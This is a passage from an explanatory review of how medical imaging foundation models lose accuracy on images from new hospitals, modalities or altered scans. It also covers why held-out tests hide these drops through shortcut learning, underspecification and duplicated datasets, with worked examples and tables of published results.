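Wahd and colleagues suggest that ultrasound is too different from the data these models learned from, partly because of speckle, a grainy interference pattern. But SAM and SAM 2 had trained only on ordinary images, so unfamiliarity with ultrasound can't explain why MedSAM did so much worse than they did. Fine-tuning on other medical images may have damaged abilities SAM already had.

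MedSAM may also have marked most of the area inside each box. Bone on ultrasound is often a thin curved line, so a box around it contains mainly background. MedSAM's IoU for the hip was 0.083, the score it would get by filling the whole box if bone took up 8.3% of it. Scores this low could also come from a fault in the set-up, such as images prepared in the wrong format.

Training for the specific task worked much better. Wahd and colleagues trained a small network to produce prompts for SAM 2 and left SAM 2 unchanged. The Dice score for the wrist rose from 63.5% with a ground-truth box to about 83% with no box. The test images came from different patients but the same collection as the training images, so the test was in-distribution.

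Fine-tuned versions of SAM can keep most of their accuracy at new hospitals if they are given a box around the target. *On the Out of Distribution Robustness of Foundation Models* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2023) tested an early form of the MedSAM method, which trains only SAM's mask decoder. The model was trained on prostate MRI scans from one source and tested on scans from that source and three others. Its IoU was 91% at the original source and 83–85% at the others. Four U-Nets trained on the same scans fell from 76–78% to between 35% and 63%.

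SAM again had an easier task than the U-Nets, because at every site it was given a box based on the true outline and shifted slightly. The result is good evidence that SAM can trace a prostate on scans from a new source, but the experiment did not test whether SAM could find one.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA on altered images

The way researchers fine-tune a model may affect how much accuracy it loses on poor-quality images. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned MedSAM and SAM-Med2D in several ways on five datasets, then tested the resulting models with 19 of the benchmark's 40 alterations.

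They set the strength of each alteration with SSIM, a measure of how similar two images are in brightness, contrast and structure. Identical images have an SSIM of 1. At the mildest of the five levels, the altered image had an SSIM of 0.90–0.98 with the original, and at the strongest, 0.50–0.59. They used software to find the amount of blur or noise that produced each value, although some alterations never reached the strongest level.

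This makes different alterations roughly comparable, but they may still remove different amounts of medical information. Shifting the whole image slightly can lower SSIM a lot without hiding a lesion, while a bright reflection over a small polyp may hide it and barely change SSIM.

Across both models, the alterations lowered IoU by an average of 0.048 after LoRA and 0.025 after full fine-tuning. Cui and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning method is the main influence on robustness, but the results for each model are less clear. In the table, the figures for unaltered images and for modality-specific alterations are averages over the five datasets.

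| Model and method | IoU, unaltered images | Loss, general alterations | Loss, modality-specific alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSAM, full | 0.910 | 0.021 | 0.026 |
| MedSAM, LoRA | 0.833 | 0.025 | 0.037 |
| SAM-Med2D, full | 0.896 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| SAM-Med2D, LoRA | 0.767 | 0.051 | 0.057 |

Most of the gap comes from SAM-Med2D. For MedSAM, the gap under general alterations is only 0.004, and it depends on a single dataset. LoRA lost 0.048 on the optic disc, a structure at the back of the eye, while full fine-tuning lost 0.011, but LoRA lost less on skin lesions, brain tumours and polyps. Without the optic disc, LoRA would have the smaller average loss, 0.020 against 0.024.

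With LoRA, MedSAM scored about 8 points of IoU lower on unaltered images and SAM-Med2D about 13 points lower, far more than any difference in robustness. All the methods were trained with the same learning rate and number of rounds. LoRA often needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, so the LoRA versions may have had too little training.

Training a small number of weights doesn't always have this drawback. SAM-Med2D's adapters reached an average IoU of 0.880 on unaltered images, close to full fine-tuning, and lost 0.029 under general alterations.

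Even the larger losses were modest. LoRA's average loss rose from 0.028 with low-strength alterations to 0.065 with high-strength ones, and full fine-tuning lost less at every strength. But these models had trained on images from the same five datasets, so the test measures how well they handle artefacts but doesn't show how they would perform at another hospital. Polyp images had the largest average loss, at 0.050, and brain MRI the smallest, at 0.019. Nine of the 15 most harmful alterations were specific to one imaging modality, so a test that used only general blur and noise would have missed many of the worst failures.

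### Medical language models on altered images

Cui and colleagues' results for vision-language models seem to favour medical training. MedGemma lost only about 3 points when answering questions about degraded images, while Gemini-2.5-flash lost 36.

Medical training may not be the reason for MedGemma's stability. GPT-4o-mini, a general model, scored 50.0% on unaltered images and lost about 6 points on altered ones, so a general model can be fairly stable too. The general models were also more accurate than MedGemma on unaltered images, so MedGemma had fewer correct answers to lose. Gemini's accuracy on altered images was about 31%. The better choice for a hospital depends on how often its images are poor.

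Fine-tuned medical models were much worse at drawing a box around a structure named in the prompt when the image had been altered. After LoRA fine-tuning, MedGemma located 65.4% of the structures on unaltered images but only 22.3% on altered ones. The newer MedGemma-1.5 fell from 69.2% to 29.0%. General models without fine-tuning located at most 10% even on unaltered images.

Cui and colleagues infer that fine-tuning gives a model new skills but makes it less robust. This experiment can't establish that, because they didn't test a fully fine-tuned version on the same task. The scoring may also exaggerate the drop. A box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5, so a small decrease from 0.55 to 0.45 changes it from correct to incorrect.

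Image-captioning scores hardly changed, but that isn't very reassuring because the metric, BLEU, counts the word sequences a caption shares with a reference. A caption that places a tumour in the left lung instead of the right would lose very little of its score.

### Hospital signatures in pathology models

The models discussed so far started with general training. Pathology foundation models instead learn mainly from tissue slides, often a very large number. They should therefore have no trouble with this type of image, but the slides also contain non-biological information.

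The usual stain for a tissue slide combines a dye that colours cell nuclei blue-purple with one that colours most other tissue pink. The shades depend on the reagents and the laboratory's procedure, and the scanner also affects colour and sharpness. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) describes these as sources of variation unrelated to the patient's disease. Together they give a hospital's slides a recognizable look.

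Most pathology models learn from unlabelled tiles of stained tissue slides. Their training rewards them for representing visible differences between tiles. It doesn't distinguish differences caused by cancer from those caused by the stain, so the models learn both.

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced the robustness index to compare the two influences. This is the study in which the features of nine of ten models identified the medical centre with 93–99% accuracy. The index uses a tile's nearest neighbours, meaning the tiles whose features are most similar to its own. The researchers took the 50 nearest neighbours of every tile and calculated:

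Robustness index = neighbours with the same tissue or cancer type / neighbours from the same medical centre

For example, if a colon tile from hospital A has 50 neighbours, of which 30 are colon tiles and 40 are from hospital A, the ratio is 30/40 = 0.75. Some neighbours are colon tiles from hospital A, so they count in both totals. The index adds up each count across all tiles before dividing.

An index above 1 means that tissue type influences the features more than the hospital does, but it doesn't mean that the model is good. The test used 2,000 tiles from five organs and five centres, and two randomly chosen tiles had a 21% chance of sharing an organ and the same chance of sharing a centre. A model that produced random features would therefore have an index of about 1.

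| Model | Robustness index |
|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 |
| Phikon | 0.84 |
| UNI | 0.88 |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 |
| Virchow | 0.93 |
| Virchow2 | 1.2 |

Virchow2 was the only model with an index above 1. The newer Phikon-v2 had a lower index than the original Phikon. A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's features identified the centre for 99.3% of tiles and the organ for 83.0%, partly because the organ is harder to identify. Some tiles may contain too little information to identify the organ, while the stain, which helps identify the centre, is visible on almost any tile.

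A diagnostic classifier can ignore features that reveal the hospital, so these features aren't harmful in themselves. De Jong and colleagues therefore examined the mistakes of a classifier that gave each tile the most common label among its neighbours. When it confused colon and breast tissue, they checked which hospital the misleading neighbours came from. If the hospital had no influence, about 20% would come from the same one as the misclassified tile. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did.

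A classifier that relies on neighbours is especially vulnerable to this problem. De Jong and colleagues also tried logistic regression, which can weight some features more than others, but it tended to fail on the same tiles. This suggests the hospital affected both methods, though some of those tiles may just have been hard to classify.

### PathoROB and attempts at correction

The study grew into PathoROB, a benchmark with 28 tissue and disease classes from 34 medical centres. In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) used it to test 20 models and found weaknesses in all of them. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that their scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. These scores aren't comparable with the numbers in the table, because PathoROB uses a different version of the index.

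BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part in the work, describes how the signature can cause a misdiagnosis. One classifier had learned to associate a hospital with healthy tissue, so it classified a clearly malignant tile from that hospital as normal with high confidence.

There are two main ways to correct for differences between hospitals without retraining the foundation model. Stain normalization adjusts the colours of all slides towards a common standard before the model processes them. Batch correction adjusts the model's features afterwards to reduce systematic differences between hospitals. Kömen and colleagues found that such corrections considerably reduced the risk of errors but didn't eliminate it. Removing the differences completely is difficult because hospitals also treat different patients. If one hospital's patients have more aggressive cancers, a correction that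 makes its slides resemble those from other hospitals may remove some of the information about the cancer.

Further training can also reduce the signature a dataset leaves in a model's features. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a variant of LoRA on heavily altered images, and the resulting features contained fewer traces of the dataset. Low-rank training can therefore make a model more robust when the training images include the right variation. This is a counterexample to Cui and colleagues' ranking of LoRA as the least robust method.

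Some newer models have reportedly made progress on the signature problem. *Atlas 2* (2026) reports that its model is the most robust pathology model. This claim should be checked independently, because Aignostics, the company behind Atlas 2, also helped create PathoROB.

### Pathology models under harder tests

PathoROB mainly measures the hospital's influence on a model's features. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) instead measured diagnostic accuracy on altered tiles. They tested 12 pathology models and two older networks, ResNet18 and ResNet50, on four datasets with 11 kinds of alteration. They kept each model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its features.

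Their summary score, the perturbation performance index, is the average AUC over L evenly spaced strengths of an alteration:

PPI = (AUC₁ + AUC₂ + … + AUC_L) / L

The score was about 0.8–1.0 for geometric changes such as rotation, 0.6–0.75 for changes in stain and 0.4–0.6 for changes such as noise and brightness. A score of 0.4 is worse than guessing, which is possible because software searched for the version of each alteration that harmed the model most, within the permitted strength. These figures describe a worst case, since the noise from an ordinary scanner isn't selected to cause errors.

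A second test made the training and test tiles deliberately different. The researchers sorted the tiles of each class into five groups by feature similarity, trained the classifier on four groups and tested it on the fifth. The average AUC was lower than with random groups, by 0.02 on one dataset and 0.23 on another. The strongest models, including Virchow2 and UNI2, lost about 0.07 on average, while some older or smaller models and the ResNets lost up to 0.36.

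Because these groups aren't hospitals, the shift between them could be larger or smaller than the shift between hospitals. The pathology models were still consistently more robust than the ResNets in both tests. This suggests that pathology training helps, though the models also differ from the ResNets in design.

The ranking of individual models depends heavily on the test. Phikon-v2 was among the most robust models on altered tiles, but de Jong and colleagues found that its features mainly reflected which hospital an image came from. A buyer who saw only one of these results could easily misjudge how the model would do at a new hospital.

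### Mammograms from outside datasets

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift* (Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models on mammograms from many countries. The three tasks were to detect cancer, classify breast density, and predict the radiologist's BI-RADS category, which runs from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious).

They again left each model unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its features. They trained the BI-RADS classifiers on a Vietnamese dataset, the density classifiers on an American one called EMBED, and the cancer classifiers on an Australian one. They then tested each classifier on whichever of 12 other datasets had suitable labels for its task.

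Average AUC was 0.092 lower on the outside datasets for both BI-RADS and density. For cancer, it was 0.017 higher, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the datasets define cancer differently. With the Vietnamese data, for example, the researchers counted BI-RADS 1 and 2 as healthy and 5 as cancer, which makes the task easier by leaving out the uncertain cases in between.

The table shows the average AUC on outside datasets for seven of the models.

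| Model | Pretraining | BI-RADS | Density | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Ordinary images | 0.635 | 0.848 | 0.677 |
| DINOv3-EMBED | Ordinary images, then mammograms | 0.601 | 0.853 | 0.626 |
| RAD-DINO | Radiology images | 0.588 | 0.845 | 0.565 |
| VersaMammo | Mammograms | 0.559 | 0.853 | 0.581 |
| GLAM | Mammograms with text | 0.581 | 0.857 | 0.610 |
| MaMA | Mammograms with text | 0.646 | 0.865 | 0.718 |
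| Mammo-FM | Mammograms with text | 0.688 | 0.846 | 0.714 |

The clearest evidence on the effect of medical training comes from comparing DINOv3 with DINOv3-EMBED, which the researchers made by training DINOv3 further on EMBED. The extra training raised AUC by 0.005 for density but lowered it by 0.034 for BI-RADS and 0.051 for cancer. Density was also the one task whose classifier they trained on EMBED. Training on more mammograms from a single dataset evidently didn't make the model better at mammograms in general.

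Models trained to match mammograms with text did best. MaMA's text came from structured data that included breast density, which may explain why it had the best results on density. Mammo-FM learned from real clinical reports and did best on BI-RADS. It was especially strong on two unusual datasets, contrast-enhanced mammograms and scanned film.

Training with text doesn't guarantee good results either. GLAM also trained on mammograms with text, but DINOv3 beat it at predicting BI-RADS and cancer. Mammo-FM trained on two private datasets as well as EMBED, so the variety of its images may have helped as much as the reports. Some models had also trained on unlabelled images from the datasets used as outside tests, which gave them a small advantage.

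VersaMammo's scores in the independent study look surprisingly low compared with its developers' own results. *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports that the model came first in 20 of 24 external tests. The independent study used an earlier stage of the model, before its developers refined it with help from a second network, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. A hospital would still want an independent test of the finished model.

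All these AUCs are low for clinical use, though full fine-tuning might produce better results than a simple classifier on fixed features.

Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues also plotted the features of five models. Every plot showed which dataset the mammograms came from, even for MaMA and Mammo-FM, which were among the best models on outside data. Removing every trace of the source, such as the hospital signatures in pathology, may therefore not be necessary, as long as the diagnosis doesn't depend on them.

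### CT models on MRI scans

Models can lose much more accuracy when moved to a new modality than when moved to a new dataset. *Zero-shot Domain Generalization of Foundational Models for 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (Chattopadhyay, Demir and Niethammer, 2025) tested six medical models on 12 datasets of CT and MRI scans. Unlike SAM, these models process a scan as a volume. The paper compared their scores with published scores for nnU-Net, a standard medical network trained separately on each dataset.

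The table shows Dice scores for abdominal organs on one CT dataset and two MRI datasets.

| Model and prompt | Training scans | FLARE'22, CT | CHAOS, MRI | AMOS'22, MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSEFT, no prompt | CT | 75.1% | 23.8% | 38.7% |
| VISTA3D, no prompt | CT | 87.3% | 24.1% | 42.3% |
| SegVol, five clicks | CT | 68.3% | 80.3% | 60.2% |
| MRSegmentator, no prompt | CT and MRI | 88.9% | 89.8% | 74.9% |
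| SAM-Med3D, ten clicks | CT and MRI | 87.3% | 91.8% | 77.5% |
| SAT-Pro, text | CT, MRI and PET | 91.1% | 87.3% | 78.9% |
| nnU-Net | Same dataset | 93.4% | 88.9% | 86.4% |

FSEFT and VISTA3D had learned to outline these organs on CT but failed badly on MRI. A given tissue has roughly the same values on every CT scan, but its brightness on MRI depends on the scanner settings. A model trained on CT can therefore learn rules about brightness that are useless on MRI.

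The three models trained on both modalities did far better, and two of them beat nnU-Net on CHAOS. On one set of prostate MRI scans, SAM-Med3D scored 89.9% and nnU-Net 87.6%. A model with good medical training can evidently match a specialist network on some data. However, SAM-Med3D had ten clicks to guide it, while nnU-Net ran without guidance.

Prompts can also compensate for missing training. SegVol was trained only on CT but scored 80.3% on CHAOS with five clicks, compared with 10.1% with a box. Chattopadhyay and colleagues think this is because a box also contains background, which the model may confuse with the organ in an unfamiliar modality, while a click always lands on the organ.

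Leaving body parts out of the training data caused an even more complete failure with text prompts. SegVol wasn't trained on the prostate or the heart, and with only text prompts its Dice was at most 0.2% on every dataset of either organ. Five clicks raised it to 55–67% for the prostate and 40–47% for the heart. SAM 3 failed similarly when prompted with the word "polyp".

Even within the same modality, most of the models scored lower than the specialist. On FLARE'22, VISTA3D scored 6 points below nnU-Net and FSEFT 18 points below. These gaps don't measure how much accuracy the models lost on data from a new source, because the study doesn't compare these scores with the models' own scores on familiar data.

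SAT-Pro's results may be too favourable. The nnU-Net scores come from SAT's developers, who had trained those networks on the same datasets, so SAT's training may have included some of this data. Chattopadhyay and colleagues marked and excluded training datasets for the three models that take no prompts, but did not do so for the other three.

### Variety and size of the training data

Adding a missing modality to the training data is manageable because the number of scan types is limited. But no training set can include every combination of stain, scanner and patients found across hospitals, so a model has to learn which differences to ignore.

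More training data seems to help. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and robustness among Kömen and colleagues' 20 models. However, *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* notes that studies have found strong traces of the hospital and scanner regardless of how much data a model trained on. Both findings can be true if more data weakens these traces without removing them.

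The benefit of a larger model is less clear. Yajnik and colleagues found that robustness to altered tiles stopped improving at about 300–600 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Models with more than a billion parameters did no better and sometimes slightly worse.

The variety of the training data may matter more than the amount of data or the size of the model. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* suggests that data diversity matters more than volume, and BIFOLD reports that larger models trained on more diverse data did best on PathoROB. This would also explain why further training on EMBED alone failed to improve DINOv3 on two of three mammography tasks. A model trained on images of the same disease under many stains has a better chance of learning to ignore the stain.

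This explanation is plausible but not proven, because the models in these comparisons differ in many ways. A developer with more slides often has slides from more hospitals and uses newer training methods. A direct test would be to train several versions of the same model on equal numbers of slides from one, ten or fifty hospitals, then compare them at hospitals that contributed no training slides.

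## Why does a test on data from the same source hide the drop?

An in-distribution test measures a model's accuracy on new cases like those it was trained on. If the model gets answers right by recognizing the hospital, or by using rules that work only on familiar datasets, the test still counts them as correct. The score can therefore be very precise and still poorly predict the model's accuracy at another hospital.

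### What a held-out test estimates

Developers usually shuffle their cases, train the model on most of them and test it on the rest, so the training and test cases come from the same hospitals, scanners and kinds of patient, in about the same proportions. The test error is a fair estimate of the error on future cases from that same mixture.

If a model answers a share p of n independent test cases correctly, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

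±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 90% accuracy on 10,000 cases, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.006, or ±0.6 percentage points. A million cases would narrow it to ±0.06 points. Neither margin applies to another hospital, because the formula holds only if future cases come from the same mixture as the test cases.

The margin of error is too narrow even for the original hospitals if the cases aren't independent, because ten X-rays of one patient provide less information than one X-ray from each of ten patients. Careful developers keep all of a patient's images in either the training set or the test set, so that the model can't benefit from recognizing the patient, but the same hospitals still appear in both sets.

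### When the hospital predicts the diagnosis

Suppose half the cases come from hospital A, where 90% of patients are ill, and half from hospital B, where 10% are ill. A model could learn to recognize the hospital from the scan and call every patient from A ill and every patient from B healthy. It could instead use a true sign of the disease, which gives the right answer for 80% of ill patients and 80% of healthy ones. On new test cases from the same two hospitals, the first rule is right 90% of the time and the second 80%, so the test favors the first. At a new hospital where half the patients are ill and the scans look like those from A, the first rule calls everyone ill and is right only 50% of the time, while the second is still right 80% of the time if the sign works equally well there.

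| Rule | Hospital A | Hospital B | Held-out test | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "From A means ill" | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| True sign | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

On the held-out test, the shortcut scores 10 points higher than the true sign. At the new hospital, using the shortcut labels every patient as ill and is right only half the time, while the true sign is as accurate as before.

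Combining the two rules doesn't help. Of 100 patients at hospital A, 90 are ill and 10 are healthy. The sign is absent in 18 of the ill patients and 8 of the healthy ones, so 18 of the 26 patients without it (69%) are ill. The best guess for them is still "ill", and by the same reasoning the best guess at B is always "healthy". A model with only these two pieces of information is therefore most accurate at the training hospitals when it ignores the true sign. More training data from A and B would not change this.

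*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this a structural failure, in which a model scores better on the training data by learning the wrong rule.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gave the classic demonstration with real scans in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and a hospital network in Indiana. The labels indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana.

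A network pretrained on photographs and fine-tuned on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out patients from those two sources, but 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

A separate network, trained to identify the source of an X-ray, was right for 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images and 99.95% of the NIH ones. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right, but cropping them out would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

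Knowing a patient's hospital was also very useful for predicting pneumonia. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861, higher than the network's AUC in Indiana.

The pneumonia network's AUC was 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 among NIH patients alone. In about 73% of the pairs that AUC compares in the combined test, the ill patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH (estimated from the overall pneumonia rates). The network could rank such a pair correctly just by recognizing the hospital. Its AUC of 0.815 in Indiana was no worse than its AUC within either training source, so the apparent drop came mostly from an inflated score on the combined test.

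Zech and colleagues then tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each training source, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two sources.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | Internal AUC | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
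| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

A developer who chose the network with the best internal AUC would have picked the one with the worst AUC in Indiana. When the two sources had equal pneumonia rates, the gap between the internal and external scores almost disappeared.

The experiment is strong evidence that unequal disease rates inflate the internal score. It is weaker evidence that they make the network worse elsewhere, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence intervals on the Indiana X-rays overlap, at 0.552 to 0.730 for the network in the top row and 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced one.

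Some networks showed no clear drop in Indiana. The AUC of one trained only on NIH X-rays was 0.750 internally and 0.725 in Indiana, and that of one trained only on Mount Sinai X-rays was 0.802 internally and 0.756 in Indiana. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with 39 cases a real drop could easily have gone undetected. Both networks did significantly worse on each other's X-rays, with an AUC of 0.695 for the NIH network and 0.717 for the Mount Sinai network. Differences in labelling may have contributed, because the software that labelled the Mount Sinai reports counted pneumonia even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

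### Shortcuts within one hospital and at every hospital

Even when a model is trained and tested at a single hospital, it can use differences between X-ray machines to help predict a diagnosis. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency X-rays with black and white reversed. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, so recognizing the machine helped predict the diagnosis.

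Other shortcuts exist at nearly every hospital. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest tube, which is easy to see on an X-ray. Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the tube and then miss a pneumothorax in a new patient who has no tube yet. A test on another hospital's archive might not reveal this, since many of its patients with a pneumothorax would also have tubes.

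*Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) gives further examples of shortcuts, such as ink circles around suspicious skin lesions and measuring marks on ultrasound images. It also finds that shortcuts can affect models that outline structures, not only those that diagnose.

Researchers can look for shortcuts by hiding parts of an image and checking whether the model still gets the right answer. *Mask of truth* (2024) used such tests and reports strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays. The AUCs for glaucoma, an eye disease, showed no sign of a shortcut, but the paper suggests that one may be better hidden there. Finding no sign of a shortcut with masked images therefore doesn't rule one out.

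### Equal scores, different models

Sometimes the test gives good and bad models the same score. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but may behave very differently elsewhere.

They illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others per day, and D the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/D. For example:

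| β | D | Early growth rate | Infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 days | 0.3 − 1/10 = 0.2 | 30% of the population |
| 0.7 | 2 days | 0.7 − 1/2 = 0.2 | 5% of the population |

The two versions fit the early data equally well but predict very different epidemics. Held-out days from the same period couldn't show which is right.

The random starting values of a neural network's weights can determine which version training produces. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network to detect diabetic eye disease, using the same images and changing only those starting values. The copies' AUCs varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. The camera test had fewer images (287 against 3,712), but that was unlikely to explain the extra variation (p = 0.007).

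Two of the copies gave almost equally reliable risk estimates for all four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed for the unfamiliar type. A hospital with the new camera could have received either copy, and the standard test gave no reason to prefer one.

The same researchers' evidence on skin images is much weaker. They tested ten copies of a model on four skin types and found unusual variation between the copies for only one type (p = 0.03). With four comparisons, at least one p-value that low would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

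Researchers trained 15 versions of a model to predict sudden kidney injury from the hospital records of 703,782 patients. All had similar scores on the ordinary test. When the researchers changed the time of day in the records and removed blood tests that weren't needed to diagnose kidney injury, the models did worse and their scores spread further apart. Even when two versions differed only in their random starting values, most of the decisions that changed in one were for different patients or times than those that changed in the other.

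The timing of a blood test often reflects staff routines, since doctors order extra tests for patients they are worried about. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time information did just as well on the ordinary test. The training data had allowed the models to rely on timing but had not required it. This differs from the example with hospitals A and B, where giving up the shortcut lowers the internal score. (Kidney function does vary somewhat during the day, so timing also contains a little medical information.)

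Large-scale pretraining doesn't necessarily solve the problem. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 30 copies of an image model that had been pretrained on 300 million photographs. Accuracy averaged 86.2% on ordinary photographs and 46.2% on photographs with altered contrast, and the standard deviation across copies rose from 0.1 to 1.9 points. In tests of the language model BERT, the random starting values used in pretraining also affected how strongly the model relied on gender stereotypes. These models date from 2020, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones. But even if one trained copy of a model does well on external data, a retrained copy may still do worse.

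### When an outside dataset contains familiar scans

A test dataset may contain patients from the training data even if it has a different name, so it isn't necessarily an external test. Researchers often combine public datasets into larger collections, which other researchers then combine again. For example, the liver scans in LiTS also appear in MSD03, and later collections include one or both datasets.

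Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, searched for such overlaps among 565,000 three-dimensional medical images from 1,034 public datasets. They gave each image a short fingerprint that stays similar after small changes to the file, then compared the fingerprints. They found at least 118,000 duplicate pairs, involving 65,000 images. There are more pairs than images because one image can appear in several datasets, and four copies of a scan, for example, make six pairs.

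About 11.5% of the images had at least one duplicate, and the method doesn't find every copy. The study doesn't measure how much these duplicates have raised published scores. A model's correct answer on a duplicate may come from memory, as it may when a language model has already seen an exam question. A box drawn from the true outline, however, can inflate a score even on a new scan.

### Scan types in 17 brain MRI datasets

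*Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (Luu and Tuchinov, preprint, October 2026) challenges the idea that models fail on new datasets mainly because they recognize which source the data came from. Luu and Tuchinov tested this idea with 4,167 brain scans from 17 public datasets. The people scanned included healthy volunteers and patients with tumours, multiple sclerosis, stroke, epilepsy and dementia.

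The task was to recognize the MRI sequence, the scanner settings that determine which tissues look bright or dark. Fluid looks dark on a T1 scan and bright on a T2 scan. FLAIR resembles T2 but suppresses the signal from fluid, and T1c is a T1 scan taken after an injection of contrast agent. Recognizing the sequence is much easier than diagnosing a disease, which makes it a useful test. If a model can learn to recognize the sequence in every dataset, information missing from the images can't explain why it fails on a new one.

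The researchers compared eight ways of turning a scan into numerical features. Seven used neural networks with fixed weights, and one used simple statistics such as brightness and sharpness. They then used the features to train a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.

In the main test, the classifier was trained on 16 datasets and tested on the remaining one, and this was repeated until each of the 17 had been the test set. The table shows balanced accuracy. The last column is the average for the ten datasets that contain more than one sequence.

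| Features | Pretraining | Naming the source dataset | Sequence, within each dataset | Sequence, all datasets mixed | Sequence, unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistics | None | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Untrained network | None | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| MedicalNet | MRI and CT | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| SwinUNETR | CT | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| BrainIAC | Brain MRI | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
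| BrainFM | Brain MRI | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| 3DINO | MRI, CT and PET | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| SAM-Med3D | CT and MRI | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.69 |

Accuracy was 0.84–0.97 within datasets but only 0.44–0.72 on unseen ones. This comparison slightly exaggerates the loss because four of the ten datasets contain only two or three of the sequences, so a classifier trained within one of them has fewer options to choose from. When all the datasets were mixed, the classifier always had four options, and its accuracy was still 0.72–0.95. In that test, it had trained on other patients from every dataset, so it could learn what each sequence looked like in each dataset.

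The two models with the broadest pretraining, 3DINO and SAM-Med3D, did best on unseen datasets, and both beat the untrained network on all ten. BrainIAC and BrainFM, which were trained specifically on brain MRI, did not do significantly better than the untrained network. This fits the evidence from pathology and mammography that varied training data may matter more than a close match to the task, but two models of each kind are too few to show this conclusively.

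The method of scaling brightness also affected accuracy. Changing the method raised MedicalNet's accuracy on unseen datasets from 0.44 to 0.60, and giving 3DINO the less suitable method lowered its accuracy from 0.72 to 0.62. Some of the difference between models therefore comes from how the researchers prepared the scans.

### A shift or a different direction

We can treat each scan's features as a point in space. A classifier may fail on a new dataset because all the points have shifted in the same way, or because the direction of the difference between sequences has changed. A made-up example with two features shows why these failures need different remedies. The table gives the average position of each sequence.

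| Dataset | T1 | T2 | Centre | From centre to T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, used for training | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B, shifted | (5, 4) | (7, 4) | (6, 4) | (1, 0) |
| C, different direction | (2, −1) | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |

A classifier trained on dataset A learns to label a scan T2 if its first feature is above 2. In dataset B, scans from both sequences are above 2, so it labels them all T2. Subtracting each dataset's centre from its points fixes this, because the points in A and B then have the same positions. It doesn't help with C, where the sequences differ only in the second feature, which the classifier doesn't use. A classifier trained on C alone could easily tell the sequences apart.

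Luu and Tuchinov ran this centring test on the real features in two ways. One version subtracted each dataset's average. The other used the correct labels to give every sequence equal weight in that average, so that a dataset with many T1 scans wouldn't have a misleading centre. Neither version significantly changed accuracy on unseen datasets for any of the eight sets of features. The largest gain was 0.06, for 3DINO. A comparison of ten datasets could miss a modest improvement, but a simple shift doesn't explain most of the loss.

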